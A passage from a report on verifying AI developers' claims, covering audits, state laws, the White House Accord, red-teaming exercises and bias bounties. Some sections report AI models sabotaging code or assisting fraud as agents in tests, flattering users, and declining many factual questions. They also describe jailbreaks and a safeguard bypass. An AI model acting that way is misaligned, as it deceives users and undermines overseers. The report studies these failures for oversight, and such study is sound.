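2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. To get a licence and keep it, each must demonstrate that its approach achieves the outcome.
3. It requires the companies it wants to regulate to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one.
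4. The private regulators turn the outcome into technical requirements and oversee their clients. They compete to find cheaper and better ways of doing this.
5. The government oversees the regulators and the market between them.

These private regulators would design much of the standard they check companies against, whereas an ordinary auditor applies an existing one. The scheme differs from self-regulation because the government would decide what the industry has to achieve.

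The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield discussed two cases from other industries as warnings. Credit rating agencies earned their fees from the issuers of the securities they rated in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, and the US aviation regulator had delegated much of its safety checking to Boeing's own employees before the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Clark and Hadfield found more hopeful lessons in the private bodies that certify medical devices and in the approved regulators that oversee British lawyers.

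The scheme's main protection against lenient regulators is the government's power to withdraw their licences, so it can only work as well as the government can measure the outcome. A government can count drone crashes and withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients have too many. But for frontier AI, the most important outcome may be avoiding a catastrophe that has never happened, and a careless regulator could have the same perfect record as an excellent one for years. The government would then have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires the expertise it had hoped to get from the market.

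How the government pays private regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) used game theory to model a regulatory market, assuming that the government could force AI companies to use at least one regulator. In the model, rewarding regulators only when they caught unsafe behaviour worked badly, because companies adapted to how much effort regulators made, which discouraged regulators from developing better methods. Paying regulators by default and withholding the reward if they missed something they should have caught worked better, although this requires somebody to find out what they missed.

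### What state legislatures did with the idea

A similar idea reached American state legislatures in proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs), state-approved private bodies that would check AI developers. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers certified by an IVO some protection in lawsuits over harm. This would have encouraged companies to volunteer for certification, but it would also have given them more reason to seek a lenient certifier.

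The measures that passed in 2026 were more cautious. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California bills on which the group had testified. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups of stakeholders to set standards and procedures for independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. In Virginia, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

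California's working groups closely resemble the task force that Brundage and colleagues requested six years earlier, though a state agency will run them. As the Coalition describes them, neither California measure requires developers to buy an audit. Illinois has created that requirement, but New York City tried a mandatory AI audit first.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

Local Law 144, which New York City passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement about whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

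The auditor must calculate what share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group the tool selects, then divide each share by that of the group with the highest share. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and still comply.

Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders can't tell how many of the others broke the law, because each employer decides whether its software influences decisions enough to be covered, and an employer that decides its software isn't covered doesn't have to tell anyone. This is a particularly bad feature in a law meant to make claims verifiable.

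The New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Candidates rarely know that software has rejected them, and the city's hotline misdirected 75% of the comptroller's test calls about such tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

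The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do. The law's design is arguably more to blame than the idea of mandatory audits. The city let employers decide whether they were covered, attached no consequence to a bad audit result, and relied on complaints from people who had little way of knowing they had grounds to complain.

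### The Illinois audit requirement

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits follow a year later. California and New York already had laws on transparency and incident reporting by large AI developers, but neither required audits.

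The duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. A company will find it much harder to argue that it falls below a revenue threshold than that it falls outside a definition like New York City's. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even a repeat violation would therefore cost the smallest company covered less than 0.6% of its annual revenue. For the largest developers, the embarrassment of a bad audit would probably matter more than the fine.

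Every year, the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the act's rules on frontier AI frameworks. A framework is the developer's published plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and it must also cover cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company. The auditor's report must describe any noncompliance and include recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). The act also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

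This improves on an unaudited promise, since a company that ignores its published plan risks exposure. But the company writes the plan, so an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had complied with everything in this part of the act even if a more cautious developer would have judged the same model too dangerous to use. Clark and Hadfield wanted the government to set the outcome. The Illinois act makes companies buy oversight, as a regulatory market would, but leaves them considerable freedom to decide how much safety to aim for.

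The European Union has gone less far on audits. Kahn reported that its AI Act doesn't explicitly call for audits of how AI companies evaluate their models. Under the accompanying code of practice, though, developers of models with "systemic risks" must give external evaluators free access to test them.

### The White House Accord

The first deadline for frontier developers to hire auditors comes from a voluntary agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Elon Musk signed for SpaceX's AI business, xAI.

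Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
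4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

The September text had no dates, but the White House announced some after the companies met with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has committed to three steps by 31 December 2026: forming the internal team, hiring the external auditor and announcing a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

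The Accord is, in its own words, "morally binding", so no court can enforce it as it stands, though it leaves room for Congress to make it law. As of 6 December, the auditors had no set date for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a respected firm and showing it very little.

Under the September text, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are operating as intended, which can be true even of a weak control. The job is also narrower than it may sound in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story that quotes the White House as saying that the auditor will "monitor model safety". The minimum standards due in January might help, but they are internal standards, so much depends on who writes them and whether the auditor can criticise them.

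| Measure | What it provides | When | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies each hire an external auditor | By 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers | From 1 January 2028 | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Working groups on audit standards; a register of AI auditors | Passed in 2026 | Bans unregistered auditors |
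| Virginia HB 797 | A study of how to license auditors | Possible bill in early 2027 | Study only |

### The company pays and chooses

Both Illinois and the Accord let the audited company hire its own auditor, which gives an auditor that wants to be rehired a reason to be lenient. The 2020 paper "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" suggested that reputation could counteract this incentive, as it said happens in financial accounting, where companies prefer credible auditors.

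The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud came out. Transparency Coalition cites the collapse as evidence that auditors have a great deal to lose. They do, but the threat didn't prevent the fraud, and the US government responded by creating a new overseer for auditors. Concern for reputation is likely to work even less well with auditors of AI, because an auditor who wrongly approves a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster has a 99% chance of looking right.

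METR avoids part of the problem by taking no funding from frontier developers, but it still depends on them for access, and donations may not be enough to pay for thorough annual audits of every large developer. Insurers, investors and business customers could also create demand for audits, as Brundage told Kahn. An insurer that covers losses from an AI system's mistakes has a strong interest in an accurate audit of those risks, but much less reason to care about a catastrophe too large for any insurer to pay for.

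Pooled funding, in which companies would pay into a common fund and somebody else would choose the auditors, is a more direct remedy. Good evidence for it comes from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally hired and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. In the experimental group, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks on their readings. They reported much more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

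The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central fund alone mattered. Pollution is also much easier to measure a second time than the risk from an AI model. Even so, the experiment is better evidence than an appeal to auditors' professionalism. A common fund would not be hard to administer either, since the Accord has only six companies. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients, but none of its eight recommended next steps would change who pays for an audit. The paper relies more on disclosure of financial relationships and on standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

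### Too few auditors, with too many ties

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the companies, whoever paid them. It also reported that critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to companies and to effective altruism, a movement that promotes using evidence to do the most good and has long been concerned with AI risk. METR had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

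METR answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community had always been small and that people who had worked at frontier developers were well suited to evaluating models. Both points are reasonable, but they don't remove the appearance of a conflict. An evaluator with friends at a company may be too lenient, and one from a movement that fears AI may be too harsh. METR published criticism of Anthropic, which is some evidence that it wasn't too lenient, and agreed that the risk was low, which is some evidence that it wasn't determined to find danger.

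The usual remedy for personal ties is a cooling-off period, during which people who leave a company may not audit it and auditors may not take a job there. Brundage and colleagues recommended both restrictions, which would worsen the shortage of auditors. Kahn reported that few people have both the technical and governance expertise needed, and that the companies that need auditing often lure them away with high pay. Brundage suggested building teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities. A mixed team would also make it easier to keep a member with a conflict of interest away from the relevant part of an audit.

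Established consultancies have fewer ties to the AI safety community, but they may have less relevant experience. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations concentrate on performance and leave out problems such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. They would have the expertise and a reason to look for flaws, but few companies would willingly show their most valuable secrets to a direct competitor.

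### An auditor of auditors

A shortage of good auditors and a growing number of deadlines could easily lead to bad audits. In January 2026, Brundage warned about auditors doing poor work to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. In December, the White House gave six companies four weeks to hire an auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology said a badly designed system could also protect AI companies more than people, for instance if a company could answer every complaint by pointing to a certificate.

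*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit that the US created to inspect financial auditors after Enron and other scandals. The overseer would accredit AI auditors in tiers, endorse them for particular specialisms, and could revoke a poor auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say over its standards. Brundage argues that a nonprofit could pay better than government and so attract people who understand frontier AI, while still answering to elected officials. The proposal is more ambitious than the 2020 report, in which Brundage and colleagues doubted that licensing was feasible for such a varied field but suggested it might work for a narrow area, such as attacks designed to fool AI models.

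An overseer would be especially useful when an auditor's best evidence is secret, as much of METR's was in its November assessment of Anthropic. The overseer could read the full file, check the auditor's reasoning and report whether the conclusion followed, without revealing the secrets. California's register will control who may sell an audit, but reviewing finished audits would do more to deter careless or compliant auditors.

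An overseer like the PCAOB would complement pooled funding, not replace it, because companies audited under the PCAOB still choose and pay their auditors. Financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules. AI auditors have much less to go on because it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out. Until that improves, an overseer can more easily catch auditors who skip steps or hide conflicts of interest than auditors who follow the best available method and reach the wrong answer.

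## Red team exercises

Both auditors and developers can use red team exercises. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) traces the term to the US military, which used it as early as the 1960s for staff who modelled how the Soviet Union might behave. The idea later spread to computer security, where a company's red team imitates real attackers and looks for weaknesses in the organisation as well as in its software.

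Brundage and colleagues wanted AI developers to borrow this practice because developers often fail to foresee how their systems might go wrong or be misused. People who didn't build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker. Brundage and colleagues asked developers both to run exercises and to share what they learned about running them.

To encourage sharing, the 2020 report suggested a community of red team professionals from different companies, focused on one well-defined part of AI. They could publish methods, study cases together and give smaller companies access to skills they couldn't afford alone. The report left open how broad the community should be and how it would handle trade secrets. Makers of self-driving cars, for instance, would gain a lot from pooling their knowledge but were also competing fiercely. The report also noted a risk that testers trained in the same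 methods would miss the same flaws.

Some AI developers were already running red team exercises before 2020, so the proposed red team community would have been a bigger change than the exercises. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) dates the official start of Microsoft's AI red team to 2018, and the 2020 report mentioned a growing number of laboratories with dedicated teams.

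### How an exercise works

Exercises vary widely, but a thorough one has roughly eight steps. Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that reads and summarises a customer's email.

1. The company writes a threat model, which sets out who might cause harm, how, and to whom. Microsoft's team starts from the harm and works backwards to the ways someone could bring it about. Here the harm might be a scammer getting hold of private messages. The person in the threat model need not be malicious. Microsoft has also tested how chatbots respond to users in distress.

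2. It chooses the testers. Specialists can go deeper, a crowd brings more variety, and AI models can produce test messages in huge numbers. Feffer and colleagues found examples of all three, and found that the choice influenced which flaws turned up.

3. It decides on access. Testers may get only what a customer gets, or a version without safeguards. They also need a record of exactly which version they tested. For the email assistant they should have the whole product, because the weakness may lie in the mail software and not in the AI model.

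4. The testers probe the system and follow up whatever looks promising. Models can answer the same request differently each time, so software may then repeat an attempt many times to see how often it works.

5. Somebody grades the results for success, severity and likelihood. An AI model can do some of this grading, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found it less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where they relied on human experts.

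6. The company makes fixes. It might retrain the model, filter its inputs, restrict what the assistant can do or cancel the release. At Microsoft the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams deal with them.

7. The red team attacks again. It should try new attacks as well as the old ones, since a fix may stop only the attempts that testers reported, or may introduce a new flaw. Microsoft went through several rounds of this with its Phi-3 language models.

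8. The company decides what to publish. Feffer and colleagues suggested questions for this stage, including who will see the findings and why the company is withholding any details.

Outsiders usually see only the result of the last step. The statement "experts red-teamed this model" could describe six months of work by specialists with full access or an afternoon's work by volunteers.

### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

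*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large exercise on language models that is also one of the best documented. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the US and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

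The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They did not know which of four versions they were talking to:

- a plain language model
- a model with a prompt that told it to be helpful, honest and harmless
- a model that generated 16 replies, from which a scoring program picked the least harmful
- a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer

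Anthropic had trained the scoring program on the workers' choices between replies, and used it to build the last two versions. It therefore used attacks on one model directly to make fixes, then tested those fixes with other attacks.

According to the scoring program, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while size made little difference to the other versions. The workers' own ratings showed no clear effect of size for any version. The version that picked from 16 replies was the hardest to attack, but the researchers thought this was often because it was evasive. The simple prompt gave no significant protection, although Anthropic's earlier tests with a fixed set of questions had suggested it worked well. This result is a good argument for red teaming, because people who adapt to a model's answers can find problems that a fixed test misses.

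The exercise also showed that attacks are hard to grade. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with one another and with the original worker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. Reducing the ratings to "success" or "failure" raised it only to 0.49. The attack success rate a company measures therefore depends partly on who rates the attacks.

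Coverage was uneven too. About 50 workers produced around 80% of the attacks, and some reused a template to earn money faster. Nobody tried to get the models to write malicious code, though their training data included computer code. Anthropic's staff also knew of a successful type of attack that did not appear among the collected attacks.

We know about these weaknesses because Anthropic published its instructions, its methods and the full set of attacks (after filtering out possible personal information). Amanda Askell and Jack Clark co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 report, which had proposed a red-teaming community. Two years later, that community did not exist in any form useful to Ganguli and colleagues, who said they had worked "in isolation" and would have benefited from a community effort to settle basic questions such as who should do the testing and what counts as success.

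### The public exercise at DEF CON

In August 2023 a much larger event, open to the public, took place at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. There, 2,244 people tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reported that each person had 50 minutes to attempt as many of 21 challenges as possible. The White House supported the event. A month earlier, several AI companies had promised the White House that they would have their models tested in this way.

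The challenges included getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong or invent a landmark. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 17,469 conversations. Of these, 2,350 were attempts at the credit card challenge, and only 275 were attempts to get false information about citizens' rights, a failure that could do more harm outside a contest. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations as successes, and the organisers accepted 2,702.

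Those accepted submissions were 42% of all submissions but only 15% of all conversations, and neither percentage measures how often a model fails in ordinary use. Press coverage differed accordingly. CyberScoop wrote that the event showed wide gaps in the models' safety systems, while ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reported that the chatbots were rather hard to trick.

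OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' final report, whose most useful finding was that the most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from normal use. For example, a model often agreed with someone who spoke with authority, even when that person was wrong, so an ordinary user could get a false answer by accident. A small team of professional attackers might easily have missed how much this matters, because they don't usually talk to chatbots the way the public does.

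The exercise was of little use, though, for checking any particular company's claims, because the data did not show which company's model had produced which conversation. The systems also weren't comparable, since some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied products with extra layers of protection. The final report described its analysis as independent, but some of its authors worked at Cohere and Google, whose models were among those tested, and the companies received the report for review before publication.

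A smaller event at DEF CON in 2024 came closer to testing a claim. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers examined one open model, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, for cash bounties. They earned a bounty by showing that the model's public documentation needed more information about its purpose, abilities or hazards. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) called the event "less flashy and more procedural" than the one in 2023. Its design was probably better for verification, because participants compared one model's behaviour with what its developer had said about it.

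### Exercises become routine

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) reported that AI red teams existed mostly inside large industry and government laboratories. ChatGPT seems to have changed this more than the 2020 report did. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew about red teaming unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity. Within a year, outside experts had tested GPT-4 before its release, and OpenAI had invited specialists to join a standing Red Teaming Network.

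By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. Its experience suggests that the model is often not the weakest part of a product. In one case, the team found that a video-processing AI service used an outdated component, a flaw that typing questions into a chat window would not have revealed. An attacker could have used it to reach the company's internal systems. Microsoft updated the component and isolated it from the network.

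Another of Microsoft's exercises, which involved no attacker, tested an image generator for gender bias. Testers wrote descriptions of people, such as a secretary and a boss, without giving their sex. They generated 50 images from each description and labelled the results by hand. Repeating each request let them distinguish a consistent tendency from a one-off result.

Microsoft's paper is more useful as a guide to red teaming methods than as evidence about Microsoft. Its five case studies don't name the products, and they don't show how many of the 100 products tested had serious flaws or how many flaws remained at release.

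More recent exercises have focused more on what models do when they can act on their own. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which frontier models sabotaged code or assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents in test scenarios. Such a failure can be harder to spot than an offensive reply because the tester has to examine a whole series of actions.

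The large developers have adopted red team exercises, but the timing suggests that they would have done so without the 2020 report. Microsoft started before the report came out, and much of the later growth followed the release of products that millions of people used.

### How much the companies share

Companies and governments have shared tools fairly freely. Microsoft published PyRIT, which it uses to automate parts of its exercises. Anthropic released Petri, which uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. The UK's AI Security Institute built Inspect, the framework that participants used at DEF CON in 2024. A small company can now run tests that would have needed a specialist team in 2020, one of the benefits Brundage and colleagues had hoped for.

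Developers have also paid for testing that covers more than one company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-sponsored a public contest run by the AI security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents for a share of $171,800. The UK institute was the main sponsor and reviewed disputed results, so neither the contestants nor the developers had the final say on which attacks succeeded.

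In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

Claude did well when a user's request conflicted with a developer's instructions. It did less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on tests of jailbreaking, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules. Claude declined to answer difficult factual questions up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic, which tested OpenAI's models in turn, was concerned about possible misuse of GPT-4o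 and GPT-4.1. Anthropic also found some sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, in every model it tested except o3.

OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions, and some of its results support that caution. In one test, OpenAI took conversations in which testers had attacked its own models and replayed them unchanged to Claude. Claude did better, as one would expect of a model the testers had not targeted. In a jailbreaking test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader. Without a common set of tests, a ranking of two companies' models may mostly reflect which model's weaknesses the testers knew best.

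The exercise was still useful. OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests included unusual situations its own had not covered, and that they independently supported some of its internal findings. But both companies tested models that were already public, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before the results came out. A company can't learn from this kind of exchange whether its rival is cutting corners on a model still in development, which was the question behind the 2020 report's concern about a race to the bottom.

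The exchange also depended on goodwill between competitors. In the month the results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reported that Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder, called for more joint testing. But one exchange between two companies falls far short of a professional community with members across the industry.

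Developers have a channel they could use for regular exchanges. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023, to detect Chinese competitors copying their models. All three lose money when someone copies a model, so each has a reason to help the others. But a company that shares its red team's findings may mainly help its rivals and embarrass itself. On the whole, developers have partly adopted the request to share, exchanging tools quite readily but findings much less so.

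### What a red team can prove

Feffer and colleagues doubted that such exercises deserved policymakers' confidence. They examined six, including those on GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Testers found harmful behaviour in all six, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three led to published examples of the findings, and companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to judge whether they had fixed the problems.

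They also reviewed 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red teaming was, who should do it or what abilities to assume an attacker had. They concluded that presenting it as an answer to every possible risk "verges on security theater", which reassures people without protecting them much. An internal team may be reluctant to recommend blocking its employer's product, while an outside team willing to recommend it usually can't enforce it.

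The lack of cancelled releases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that repaired the flaws properly may have been right to release the model. The lack of published retests is a more serious problem.

Red teaming also has a statistical limit that better procedures can't remove. If testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be about 95% confident that the true success rate for attempts of that kind is below 3/*n*. After 3,000 failed attempts, that upper bound is 0.1%, so a service that receives a million similar requests a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. The bound applies only to requests like the ones in the test, and a determined attacker will look for other kinds.

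Microsoft's practitioners largely accept this. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, and cited research suggesting that a long enough prompt can draw out any reply a model has some chance of giving. They still defended red teaming because it can discover new harms, whereas standard safety tests measure known ones. They also argued that repeated rounds of attacks and repairs can make a system so hard to break that most attackers won't bother, which is the usual aim in computer security.

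This is a convincing reason to use red teaming to improve a system, and Feffer and colleagues agreed that in every case they studied, red teaming had revealed problems that more systematic methods seemed to miss. But a company that wants to use the results as evidence for a claim has to be much more careful about what they support.

| Result | What it supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
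| Testers cause a harmful failure | The failure is possible in that version, so a claim that it can't happen is false | How often users will meet it |
| Testers try and fail | The attack probably takes more skill, time or access than they had | Whether someone better equipped could do it |
| Old attacks stop working after a fix | The fix works against those attacks | Whether new attacks would succeed |
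| One model resists a set of attacks better than another | It is stronger against that set | Which model is safer overall |

A developer could turn a failed attack into a verifiable claim by giving the details: "Ten specialists with access to the final version, without its safeguards, spent 400 hours trying to obtain this information and failed." An auditor could check each of these details, and a competitor could prove the claim incomplete by succeeding in 20 hours. "Our model has undergone extensive red teaming" is too vague for either of them to test.

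Pressure to publish such claims can make red teaming less useful. Feffer and colleagues cited earlier security researchers who insisted that red teaming "is not an audit", because people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they find. A red team is most useful to a developer when its members look hard for embarrassing flaws and report them frankly. A company that expects to publish the results as proof of safety has a reason to set the team an easier task.

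## Bias and safety bounties

A company chooses its own red team and decides what that team may attack. Outsiders may notice flaws the team missed, but in 2020 they had little to gain from telling the developer. Brundage and colleagues observed that journalists, civil society groups and ordinary users had exposed many of the known biases in AI systems, often by complaining in public. The researchers hoped bounties would give outsiders both a reason to look for bias and safety problems and a formal way to report them.

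### How a software bounty works

The idea comes from computer security, where companies have paid many millions of dollars in "bug bounties". A company publishes rules, a table of rewards and a list of systems that outsiders may test. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately, with enough detail for the company's engineers to reproduce it. The company checks the report, pays the researcher and fixes the flaw. The researcher can then usually publish the finding.

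The 2020 report listed six questions that an AI bounty would have to settle. Existing programmes show what some of the answers look like.

1. *How much should each flaw earn?* Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* base the reward on an attack's probability and impact. An attack that rates high on both earns up to $13,337, one that rates medium on both earns $1,337, and one that rates low on both earns only a public credit.
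2. *How should the company collect and judge reports?* Under the May 2026 rules of its security bounty, Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same cause.
3. *When can the finder go public?* Security researchers often give a company a fixed period to respond before they publish.
4. *Where do people report problems?* Security researchers know to look for a bounty page. A chatbot user who gets a biased answer probably doesn't, and may need a form inside the product.
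5. *Who makes the repairs, and how quickly?* Anthropic promises to acknowledge a security report within three working days, but sets no deadline for fixing the flaw.
6. *How can the company avoid rewarding the wrong behaviour?* Paying for reports encourages people to send a lot of them. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reported that technology companies were receiving floods of poorly researched reports written by AI, which made the real flaws harder to find.

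### Why model behaviour is harder to price and repair

A software bug is usually in a particular piece of code, and engineers can often agree on how bad it is. A biased or dangerous answer from an AI model may result from a combination of the training data, the wording of the request and the product around the model, so there may be nothing specific to patch. Brundage and colleagues expected this problem and suggested that companies sometimes pay for a finding they can't fix, because accurate documentation still helps users.

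A dispute in June 2026 showed how little agreement there was about the severity of safeguard bypasses. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass gave attackers no special advantage. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but neither side could appeal to an accepted severity scale like the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which has long been used in software security.

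The government lifted the controls after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Repairing a model often involves this kind of trade-off, which makes it harder to say when a flaw has been fixed.

Anthropic then published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. Because the scale compares a jailbreak with existing tools, a score can fall over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021 but would score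 0 today, because every security scanner can detect the flaw. Even a good scale of this kind would not help set bounties for bias, because people disagree about what counts as harm.

### Twitter's contest

Twitter ran what it described as the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty in the summer of 2021. Concern about its automatic image cropping had started the previous autumn, when Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted that the tool favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Other users then ran their own tests with people of different races, genders and ages (Tech Brew, *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision*, 2021).

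The cropping tool used a model trained on data about where people look in pictures. PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Algorithm Found to Favor Photos of Young, Pretty White People* (2021) explains that the model gave every region a "saliency" score and the crop was centred on the highest-scoring point. Twitter's own study confirmed that the model did not treat everyone fairly. Twitter's *Sharing Learnings From the First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge* (2021) states that the company decided people should crop their own pictures and in May 2021 began changing how images appeared.

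The contest opened on 30 July. Twitter gave entrants the model and the code that produced the crops, and asked them to make their own assessment of the harm these could do. It published a scoring rubric in advance and looked for quantitative and qualitative evidence. One of the four judges, Ariel Herbert-Voss, had also co-written the 2020 report. Twitter offered five cash prizes (IAPP, *Twitter launches algorithmic bias detection challenge*) totalling $7,000 (Tech Brew, 2021).

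Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, won the first prize of $3,500. He used another AI model to generate realistic pictures of people with different physical features, then compared the scores that Twitter's model gave them. The Next Web (2021) reported that the entry showed how the model could amplify social expectations of beauty. The model gave higher scores to people who looked slim and young, with light or warm, smooth skin and stereotypically feminine features. Generated faces suit this kind of test because an investigator can change one feature and keep the rest of the picture much the same, while real photographs also differ in lighting, pose and background.

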